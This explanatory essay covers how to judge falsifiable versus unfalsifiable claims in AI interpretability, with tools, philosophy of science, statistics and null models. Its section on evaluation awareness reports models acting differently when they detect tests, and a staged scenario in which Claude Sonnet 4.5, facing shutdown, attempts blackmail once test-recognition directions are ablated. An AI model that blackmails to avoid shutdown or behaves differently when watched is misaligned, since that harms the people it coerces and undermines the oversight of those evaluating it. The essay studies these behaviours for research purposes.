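# How to Tell Testable Interpretability Research from Unfalsifiable Claims about AI Minds

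## What interpretability researchers claim about AI models

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose how to train such a model but not what it learns, and nobody can tell what it has learned by reading the program code. So researchers study the trained model roughly as a biologist studies an organism, by measuring it, disturbing it and proposing explanations.

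Explanations of AI models can be mechanistic or mentalistic. A mechanistic claim is that particular internal parts of a model carry out a particular step of its computation. A mentalistic claim describes the model in psychological words, such as "believes", "intends", "introspects" or "feels". The same experiment often leads to both. For example, a researcher finds a pattern of numbers that appears when a prompt looks like an exam question, and someone then writes a headline saying that the model knows it is being tested. The two claims need very different amounts of evidence, and it is not always clear what result would refute the headline.

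### Inside a language model

A language model takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps hundreds of times to produce a long answer.

Between the text and the probabilities lie dozens of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and each layer then adds something to that vector. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update is

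new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. After the last layer, a fixed "unembedding" matrix converts the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities. Activations are all the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, including the residual stream. They change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

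A researcher with access to the model can record every activation exactly, as often as needed, but interpreting the activations is harder. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Barez and colleagues consider this unproven for large language models, but many of the field's tools are designed to find such directions.

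### Five tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. To build one that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, they collect prompts from both, record the model's activations, and in the simplest version subtract the average activation for one group from the average for the other. The difference is a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activation lies along it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) did this with six training datasets at each of a model's 80 layers, which gave 480 probes. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

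With a probe, the researcher has to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a second network that re-describes activations as a few active "features" chosen from a large learned set. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the version rebuilt from the features, z lists how strongly each feature is active, and λ sets the price of having many active at once. The labels come afterwards: a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a name. The name is therefore a guess from examples, and the training procedure does nothing to check it.

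The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses after its last layer, to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This produces a ranked list of the tokens the model would favour if the computation stopped there. On the sequence A B C A B, for instance, C might enter the top twenty halfway through a twelve-layer model and reach first place only at the end. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last one. They often do not, and readouts from early layers can be gibberish.

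Researchers use probes, autoencoders and the logit lens to read a model's activations without changing them. In an intervention, they change an activation to see how the output changes. Ablation removes the activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces it with the value from a different run. For example, a researcher saves an activation while the model processes "The Colosseum is in the city of", inserts it into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, such as one found with a probe, to the activations while the model writes.

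To explain one behaviour of a model, researchers can propose a circuit, which is a set of the model's parts and connections that together produce the behaviour. The standard example comes from a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs, given the sequence A B C A B. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C holds a record of B. At the final B, a head in the second layer uses this record to attend to C and raise its score. Researchers have tested this explanation by ablating the heads, which reduces the ability to continue patterns from the text, as the explanation predicts.

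### What a brain scan measures

Neuroscientists drew conclusions about minds from internal signals long before researchers did so with language models, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability now has its own version of neuroscience's problems. The problems it refers to centre on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds, rather than recording neurons firing. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small boxes typically two or three millimetres on a side that each contain a very large number of neurons, and returns one number per voxel every second or two. To test whether a voxel responds to faces, a researcher compares its signal while a volunteer looks at faces with its signal while the volunteer looks at something else, such as houses. The null hypothesis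 is that the type of picture makes no difference to the voxel's signal. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Many fields call a result "significant" when p is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 means that a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the type of picture had no effect, not that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true.

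### Five levels of claim

Take the sentence "the model knows it is being tested". Behaviour alone settles little here. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, from a policy think tank, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any such awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Hence the interest in looking inside. But the sentence can carry at least five different claims, each needing more evidence than the last:

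1. The activations contain information from which an observer can decode whether a prompt belongs to a test.
2. The model uses that information, so that its output depends on it.
3. A specified mechanism picks up the signs of a test and turns them into the changed behaviour.
4. That mechanism deserves the word "knows".
5. There is an experience of knowing it.

A probe that seems to decode whether a model recognizes a test may be detecting the prompt's format instead. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from sixteen pairs of prompts that differed in whether they announced a real user or an AI evaluator. In all six models they studied, the probe at the best layer separated real chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7, and a random direction did not. But benchmark questions also differ from chats in format. Devbunova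 (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on benchmark items against chat messages, then had ordinary chat messages rewritten as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the messages in a stiff academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout. When Devbunova retrained it on data that varied format and purpose independently, the false alarm rate fell to 7.2%.

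That second probe comes much closer to what the decoding claim requires, which is correct answers even when a prompt's appearance suggests the opposite of its actual purpose. But the result covers only one model, and Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts of the same four kinds used to train it, with the opening lines of a dialogue dataset used in place of conversational tests. How well the probe would do on other kinds of prompts is unknown.

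Even if a probe can decode information from a network, later steps may not use it, so showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Heidari and colleagues had another language model grade each output from 0 to 3 for signs that the model was aware of being tested. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and that grade stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. But steering along the probe's direction raised the grades by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the four models they had enough compute to test. This shows that steering along the direction can change the output, but not that the output normally depends on it, because steering can push a model into states it would not otherwise reach.

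*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on Anthropic's Claude models, includes an ablation experiment with a staged scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, finds out that an executive plans to shut it down and is also having an affair. Before the ablation, the model wrote in its reasoning that this was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. The researchers then removed the directions tied to words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model now wrote that it suspected a test in 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still declined, now reasoning that blackmail is wrong.

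This is good evidence for use, but the figures compare the altered model with the intact one, and removing almost anything from a network may disturb it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) requires the effect to exceed that of matched controls on data the researcher did not use to find the target, which is probably the right standard. The paper also shows how easily the procedure goes wrong. A natural way to write the code zeroes an attention head's output just after the model has mixed all the heads together, instead of just before. The effects of the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and none of the five most "important" heads were the same. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a matched control in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at three layers along a test-versus-deployment direction shifted its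 results on three separate tasks, and random vectors of matched size shifted none of them.

A mechanism asks for more than a direction that matters. The researcher has to say which parts pick up the cues, where they write the result, and which later parts read it and alter the answer. Barez and colleagues give two scores for checking such a proposal, where M is a measure of the behaviour (here it could be the gap in refusal rates between test prompts and ordinary ones):

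necessity = 1 − M(proposed parts ablated) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(everything else ablated) / M(intact model)

A perfect account scores 1 on both measures, with little effect on unrelated behaviour. Real circuits rarely meet this standard. They typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, partly because networks contain redundant routes that take over when one is cut.

The mechanism behind test awareness is still largely unexplained. Nayan and colleagues leave a unified mechanistic account to future work, and their exploratory attempt with a sparse autoencoder on a very small model found mostly formatting features. Interventions have also had different effects in different models. In Sonnet 4.5, removing the test-related directions made behaviour worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing towards "evaluation" made the model comply with more harmful requests, and pushing towards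 "deployment" made it safer. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ, but they suggest that "the test-awareness direction" does not yet refer to a single thing.

A person who knows that an exam is under way can say so, plan around it, recognise it in unfamiliar wording, and stop believing it after learning that the exam was cancelled. To justify saying that a model "knows" it is being tested, researchers would have to observe one internal state that lets the model do most of these things. They would also have to rule out the deflationary explanation, which accounts for the same result without mental vocabulary. The deflationary explanation here is that the model recognises the layout of benchmarks.

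The evidence so far favours the rival explanation for a good part of the behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones, Gemma-2-9B scored an AUROC of 0.676, but it scored 0.508, about chance, on prompts that separated format from purpose. They also compared six measures of "awareness" across as many as 37 models, and only one of the fifteen pairings showed a significant correlation. With so few models, the comparison could have missed a modest correlation. Still, the correlation between recognising tests in behaviour and carrying a decodable internal signal was −0.11, and one would expect a positive correlation if both measured the same knowledge. One result counts against the rival explanation. A probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts that severely degraded the model's own answers, so some internal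 signal survives rewording even if the answers do not reflect it.

Claims that a model has experiences are of a different kind. The observations above all concern what a state responds to and what it changes. A researcher could identify the complete circuit, show that it passes every test of necessity and sufficiency, and have good reason to write "knows" without quotation marks, and still not know whether the model feels anything. Inferring feeling from function requires a theory of which functions come with experience, and there is no agreed theory. The global workspace paper compares part of Claude's processing with conscious access in humans, but takes no position on subjective experience.

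People already act on such claims. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because its outputs expressed awareness of testing too often for the results to be reliable. People also use this sort of evidence in debates about AI welfare, where some researchers have proposed internal properties like those in the workspace paper as indicators of consciousness.

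## What it means for a claim to be falsifiable

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, named in advance. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who in the lecture *Science* (1957) traced it to his experiences in Vienna in 1919. Popper described a case to Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Adler analysed it at once without having seen the child, and when Popper asked how he could be so sure, he cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper worried that the theory would have fitted any case. On Adler's account, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it may need to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child may need to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue.

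Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the Sun bends passing starlight, so that during an eclipse the stars near the Sun should appear slightly further from it than usual. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed an eclipse in 1919 and found the shift. If the photographs had clearly shown no shift, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not hold the theory would have expected to fail.

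The exact definition is in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Let B be the set of all conceivable statements of particular fact, such as "ablating this attention head in this run left the score unchanged". The potential falsifiers of a theory T are the members of B that contradict it:

F(T) = {b in B : b contradicts T}

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. This depends only on what the claim says, so a claim can be falsifiable before anyone has tested it. Popper did not consider a stray contrary result enough to call a claim falsified; he required researchers to find a reproducible effect that contradicts it.

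### Blaming something else

Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, pointed out that no experiment in physics tests one hypothesis by itself. For example, Franz Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that two particular beams should then produce light and dark bands where they meet, and he found no bands. But to derive that prediction, Wiener also had to assume, among other things, that brightness measures the average kinetic energy of the vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's proposal by giving up that assumption instead. In general, if a hypothesis H and assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply an observation that fails to appear, it follows only that at least one of them is wrong.

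W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), holding that our beliefs are tested against experience as a group, and that anyone can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, even by dismissing contrary evidence as hallucination. Philosophers often attribute this view to Duhem as well. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that they are wrong, because the fact that an experiment cannot show which assumption is false does not mean that any one of them can always be saved by changing the others.

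A failed prediction in interpretability can be blamed on many assumptions other than the hypothesis being tested. Suppose a researcher ablates the direction that a probe found and the model behaves exactly as before. The model may not use that direction, or perhaps the ablation left some of the information behind, another part of the model took over, or the code zeroed the wrong numbers. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking him apart, rather than a watchmaker, who can remove the wheels and inspect each one. Someone studying a language model can often work like the watchmaker, for instance by training a new probe on the altered activations to check whether information survived the ablation. The Duhem–Quine objection is therefore weaker here than in physics, provided researchers do these checks.

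*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, proposes requiring any paper that makes such a claim to list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and state how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. Its main example is a well-known circuit that Wang and colleagues (2023) found in the language model GPT-2 by patching activations. They did not state what the method assumed. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation can mislead researchers, because the direction they patch may not be the one the behaviour depends on.

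Popper would let a theory be rescued from a failed prediction by an added assumption only if the assumption made the theory rule out more than before. The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this rule into a standard for whole sequences of theories, which he called research programmes. He held that every theory faces "an ocean of counterexamples", as LSE's *science and pseudoscience overview and transcript* records, so a failed prediction alone should not be enough to reject one. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, an extract from his work, Lakatos counts a theory as falsified only when a rival explains its past successes, predicts facts that the old theory made improbable or impossible, and turns out to be right about some of them. A programme is progressing if its repairs lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only absorb the latest failure. Lakatos admitted that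 confirming the new predictions may take indefinitely long, which makes his standard hard to apply for a funder who has to decide this year.

Larry Laudan (1983) rejected the attempt to draw a single line between science and non-science. He argued that philosophers had been proposing such lines since Plato, and that none had persuaded most philosophers or deserved to. Pigliucci wrote a chapter disputing this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* describes a revival of the debate, in which some philosophers have given up on necessary and sufficient conditions and others want a general definition with added criteria for each discipline. We can probably grant Laudan's point here, because a reviewer of an interpretability paper needs to know what a particular claim rules out and what tests it has survived, not whether the field is a science. Laudan thought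 questions of that kind were as important as ever.

### How much a passed test is worth

Falsifiability is a low bar, since a claim can rule out something that was never likely to happen. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo therefore asks for severe tests. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), Mayo's requirement is that a claim has no warrant if people have done little or nothing that could have exposed its flaws. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, gives a formal version. Let d(x) measure how far the data x disagree with the claim, and let c be the threshold at which the researcher will reject it. The claim passes a severe test if

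d(x) < c, and

P(d(X) ≥ c, if the rival is true) ≥ 1 − β, with β small.

The data did not lead the researcher to reject the claim, but very probably would have if the rival claim were true. The researcher should also choose a rejection threshold that makes rejecting a true claim unlikely. Watson found in 2021 that the most popular software for explaining AI decisions did not test the causal effects it inferred.

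Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and update them by the rule

odds after = odds before × P(pass, if the claim is true) / P(pass, if the rival is true)

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of test matters. The claim is that a probe detects whether a prompt is a test. The deflationary rival is that it detects the layout of benchmark questions. Before any experiment, the two are equally likely. In the ordinary test, the probe has to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. It passes with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if the rival is true. In the swapped-layout test, the benchmark questions look like chats and the chats look like benchmark questions. Here the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. The probability of the claim after a pass is then

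ordinary test: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

swapped-layout test: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%

The probe was more likely to pass the ordinary test if the claim was true, but passing it gave almost no evidence for the claim. It would take eighteen independent passes to match the evidence from one pass of the swapped-layout test, and repeated runs on similar prompts are not independent. Failing the swapped-layout test would also be more informative, since it would lower the claim's probability to 18%, compared with 33% for failing the ordinary test. Mayo would rank the tests the same way without using prior odds, because if the rival were true, the ordinary test would have exposed the error 20% of the time and the swapped-layout test 90% of the time.

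The two approaches disagree about whether prior beliefs should also count. A Bayesian who gave the claim a 10% chance before the swapped-layout test would give it 47% afterward, and would accept that result because a surprising claim needs more evidence. Mayo wants to judge the test by how often it leads to error, regardless of what anyone believed beforehand.

They also disagree about when a researcher may stop collecting data. Someone who checks the results after every 10 trials and stops as soon as the difference reaches two standard errors will eventually get a "significant" result with probability 1, even if there is no effect. Mayo quotes the Bayesians Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), who accepted this but held that the data mean the same as if the researcher had fixed the number of trials in advance. Mayo thinks this stopping rule ruins the test. Watson notes that other statisticians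 have given Mayo's approach a Bayesian reading, so the two camps are not entirely separate.

The severity and Bayesian accounts differ less on selective reporting than they appear to. Suppose a researcher runs ten independent versions of the swapped-layout test and reports only one that the probe passed. If the rival is true, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the test is no longer severe. A Bayesian who knows only that there was at least one pass in ten tries should move from even odds to about 61%, not 89%. On both accounts, the reader needs to know how many versions were run. Mayo cites work by Zhou and Joachims (2023) on how, without such disclosure, the owner of an opaque system can search through enough factors to find a respectable-looking justification for almost any decision the system makes.

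### Five faults that people run together

People often call a claim unfalsifiable when its fault is a different one with a different remedy.

The claim "The model suffers, but its suffering affects neither its activations nor its outputs" is unfalsifiable. A researcher could record every number in the network and never find a conflict with it, so the only way to make the claim testable is to change it. Critics say some theories of consciousness are also unfalsifiable.

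A vague claim might become testable once somebody specifies what it means. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field needs falsifiable claims. Their example of a very weak hypothesis is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function". (A DNN is a deep neural network, and a feature-selective neuron responds mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves.) They class this as unfalsifiable because it is unclear what it would mean for such neurons not to be the "foundation". If "the foundation of" is changed to "necessary for the accuracy of", an ablation experiment can test the claim.

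Trivial claims are true by definition. Suppose a researcher uses "deception feature" to mean whichever feature is most active on a set of lies, then reports that the deception feature is most active on those lies. The definition guarantees that the report is true, even though it looks like a finding.

Other claims are clear and substantial but have not yet been tested. For example, Devbunova's retrained probe, which worked on four kinds of prompt, might also detect tests in a kind it has never been given. That claim needs an experiment, and it is right to suspend judgement until someone runs one.

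A claim can be false and still be worth making if it is precise enough to test. Radford and colleagues (2017) found a neuron in a text-predicting network whose activity tracked sentiment, meaning whether a text was positive or negative. This suggested that the network relied on the neuron to recognise sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) ablated it, and the network recognised sentiment about as well as before. Leavitt and Morcos caution that ablating a neuron after training cannot show whether the network needed such neurons in order to learn, so the result refutes only the claim that the trained network depends on this neuron.

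### "This feature represents deception"

Whether a sentence is falsifiable can depend on who asserts it. For example, a researcher might find a sparse autoencoder feature that is most active on texts in which somebody lies, and claim that it represents deception.

A colleague asks the model to play a con artist. The model lies fluently, but the feature does not activate. The researcher answers that role-play is not real deception. The colleague then finds that the feature is highly active when the model gives an honest summary of a fraud trial. The researcher replies that this is because the model is thinking about deception. When the colleague ablates the feature, the model lies as often as before, and the researcher suggests that backup features took over. Finally, the colleague steers the model along the feature, and the model writes a lot about secrets but does not lie more often. The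 researcher explains that steering pushed the model into an unnatural state.

Each of these replies could be true, but after four of them the claim no longer rules anything out. It is now compatible with the feature being inactive when the model lies and active when it is honest, and with the model lying just as often after the feature is removed or amplified.

In *Falsifiability*, Popper concedes that one cannot tell from a theory's form whether it is refutable, and that the question makes sense only with reference to how people treat the theory. He lists the usual ways people avoid refutation: adding an ad hoc assumption, changing a definition, doubting the experimenter, and doubting the theorist's acumen. The reply about role-play changes a definition, and the reply about backup features adds an assumption.

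The same replies can become scientific if they follow Popper's and Lakatos's rules for repairing a theory. A researcher who replies that role-play does not count as deception should define deception before the next experiment, perhaps as asserting something that the model denies when it has no incentive to mislead, and predict that the feature will be active on new examples of deception and inactive during role-play. A researcher who replies that backup features took over should name them, and predict that they become more active after the ablation and that removing them together with the original feature makes the model lie less. Each repair rules out more than the original claim did. If those predictions fail too, the reasonable course is to withdraw the word "deception" and say that the feature is active on text about lying.

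Setting a numerical threshold before the analysis makes it harder to quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, did this so that a claim that missed its threshold would fail in a specific way. Three of the project's most useful results came from such failures. In one, a popular shortcut for estimating the effects of patching was negatively correlated with the actual effects near the end of training.

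### What critics have asked of interpretability

Leavitt and Morcos wrote in response to two lines of research that had relied on intuition, the single-neuron work described above and work on saliency maps. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Many looked convincing but barely changed when researchers scrambled the network.

To show what a better hypothesis looks like, they improve the "foundation" sentence in steps. They first turn it into the prediction that, if feature selectivity matters, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This is falsifiable, but finding some would show little, since nobody has said how many to expect by chance or whether they could exist for another reason. They then predict that ablating such neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that ablating neurons selective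 for curves should hurt accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a prediction from a rival account: if the network spreads its information across many neurons, removing a direction that runs across them should do more damage than removing single neurons. This addition is the most valuable because a result can then favour one account over the other.

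Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability should be good enough to debug a model. They say that a falsifiable claim of that kind needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects when researchers intervene on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many current claims don't meet these requirements, because intervening on a proposed feature often changes several behaviours at once or affects similar inputs differently. In one case they cite, researchers identified a "refusal" feature using chat conversations, but it didn't carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

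Their main illustration is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose that in the data a researcher examines, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and that a certain neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is biased. If it responds to men, the model may not be. Both accounts fit every example, but they predict different neuron behavior for a female doctor and for a man who isn't a doctor. A researcher who states in advance what the neuron will do in those cases has a testable claim.

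The requirement of a stable causal unit may be too strict. A model could produce a behaviour through many shifting parts, and that claim is itself testable, as the rival hypothesis in Leavitt and Morcos shows. Lee and colleagues also grade whole methods, and rate both probes and sparse autoencoders "maybe" for falsifiability. That seems to be the only grade they could give, since the deception example used a single tool throughout, and whether the claim was falsifiable depended on what the researcher would accept as a failure.

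The usual objection to requiring a prediction in advance is that exploratory work needs no hypothesis, and this has considerable merit. Interpretability is young, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes it as still arguably "pre-paradigmatic", without a settled view of what counts as an explanation. Researchers who had to state a prediction before looking at a model would mostly test bad ideas, because they would not yet know what to look for.

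But none of the critics objects to exploration. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper separates the psychology of how people come by ideas from the logic of testing them, and says that a hypothesis can be tested only after someone has proposed it. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition indispensable as a first step, and allow that one method may suggest a hypothesis which another then tests. Lee and colleagues apply their requirements to claims that people will use to repair or evaluate a model. The reply therefore holds for exploration and the modest reports that come out of it, such as "this feature was most active on these forty texts". It does not hold for "this feature represents deception", which implies predictions about texts and situations nobody has examined yet, however the researcher arrived at it.

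Some searches through data are reliable. Mayo gives the example of checking thousands of DNA profiles in a police database for one that matches a sample from a crime scene. This works because there is certainly a culprit and the matching method rarely errs. Searching all of a model's attention heads for those behind a behaviour the model plainly has is similar, if the ablations are sound. Searching thousands of features for one that looks like deception is riskier, because the model may have no such feature and the search will still turn up a best candidate.

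## The dead salmon study and the need for comparison systems

The best-known example of a search producing a false positive is a brain scan of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the salmon, which was about 18 inches long, in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. The photographs alternated with periods of rest, and the scan took less than six minutes.

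Bennett and colleagues then tested each of 8,064 voxels for a stronger signal during the photographs than during rest. A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When they applied either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even after they relaxed the corrected threshold from 0.05 to 0.25.

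About eight of 8,064 voxels should have p-values below 0.001 by chance. The salmon scan had sixteen. That is more than expected, but researchers usually smooth fMRI data by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, so false positives come in clumps and their number varies a lot from scan to scan.

The study criticized researchers for not always correcting for multiple tests, but it did not discredit brain imaging. In the journal paper of the same title, Bennett and colleagues wrote that they meant no specific accusation against the method, and that every major software package already offered the corrections. In 2008, 74% of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* corrected for multiple tests, and at one conference session only 9 of 42 presenters did. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* later covered 388 studies and found that uncorrected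 statistics were much rarer than in three earlier surveys, which had reported rates of 41%, 19% and 6%.

### Six hundred tests

Suppose a researcher tests 600 features of a language model for a correlation with honesty, and none of them has any. Each test still has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, so the expected number of false positives is

600 × 0.05 = 30

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰⁰, which differs from 1 only in the fourteenth decimal place. A paper that showed the best few of those 30 features with their p-values would look convincing.

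The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a feature here needs a p-value below 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 600 × 0.05/600 = 5%. This limit holds even if the tests are correlated, but the correction is then stricter than necessary and misses more real effects.

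A milder approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. In the usual procedure, the researcher ranks the 600 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than 0.05 × rank/600, and reports everything up to and including it. If 60 features qualify, the effective threshold is 0.005, and about three of the 60 may be false. This is probably the better choice for screening features for further study. A claim that one particular feature tracks honesty needs the stricter guarantee.

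### False positives in standard software

Any such correction assumes that the original p-values are right. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this assumption for three widely used fMRI packages. They took scans of healthy people at rest, made up the timing of a task, and looked for brain areas that responded to it. Since there was no task, every significant result was a false positive. They ran 3 million of these analyses on randomly chosen groups.

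With the software set to a family-wise error rate of 5%, tests of single voxels produced false positives in fewer than 5% of analyses, but tests of clusters produced many more. A cluster test keeps every voxel below a lenient p-value, then checks whether any connected group of them is larger than noise would produce. When the lenient p-value was 0.01, at least half of the analyses gave false positives under some conditions. At 0.001 the rate was much lower, but still almost always above 5%. The rates were too high mainly because the software's model of how neighbouring voxels vary together was too simple. A permutation test, which estimates the effect of chance by reshuffling the data, mostly gave the right rate.

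The original *Cluster failure* paper implied that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies, and the press repeated the number. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols regretted that implication and estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the 0.01 setting and about 13,000 had used no correction for multiple comparisons. The journal first declined to print an erratum because the error was one of interpretation, but later agreed. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) estimated that the problem affected about 2,500 of 23,000 studies. Not all of those are wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better analysis.

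Flandin and Friston replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the failure was already well known and occurred only with lenient cluster thresholds. The lenient setting did cause most of the error, but nobody had shown how large the error was on real scans. The theory behind the software could not have revealed this because the theory itself was wrong. Eklund and colleagues found it by running the whole analysis on data that contained no real effect.

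### Networks that have learned nothing

A null model is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question and analysed by the same method. Researchers can use it to estimate how often the method would report a finding if the claim were false. A severe test requires this rate, which is hard to work out from theory. Neuroscientists have to make do with resting volunteers, whose brains are still active, but interpretability researchers can build a better comparison, for example by giving a copy of the network random weights.

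Adebayo and colleagues made early use of null models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to check the saliency maps that Leavitt and Morcos later criticised. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that explains the classifier's decisions should change a great deal, because the classifier is losing its ability to recognise anything. Maps from some popular methods changed little and resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Maps from other methods did change, so the check could distinguish between methods.

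John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) kept the trained network and randomised the labels. They assigned each word an arbitrary category, the same one every time the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the categories are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's category. They called this a control task and proposed judging a probe by how much more accurate it is on real grammatical categories than on arbitrary ones. Several popular probes did well on both, so their accuracy on grammar partly reflected how much the probes themselves could learn.

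*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an experiment modeled directly on the salmon study. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights, and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then tested at every layer whether the main directions of variation correlated with the sentiment of the review. Without a correction for multiple tests, some correlations were significant at p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment with some success, even though the network itself was untrained.

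A correction for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations, but it does not help when an untrained network gives a large, reproducible result. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found such results with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from examples of text that activated it, then tested whether a language model given only the description could recognise further examples.

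In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In the smallest models, randomised networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Heap and colleagues also replaced the vector for each token with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The scores dropped to near chance, which shows that the scoring method did not give high scores indiscriminately.

The variety of tokens that activate a feature separated trained from random networks more clearly. Many autoencoder features are active on only one token or a few. Features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens in the trained models, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract, but not in the randomised models. A good description score therefore shows that a feature has a recognisable pattern, which may be as simple as "active on the word *because*", but not that the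 model learned anything to produce it.

### The test, step by step

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a standard statistical test:

1. Choose a measure T of how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.
2. Compute T for the trained network.
3. Build B null models, for instance by drawing new random weights B times.
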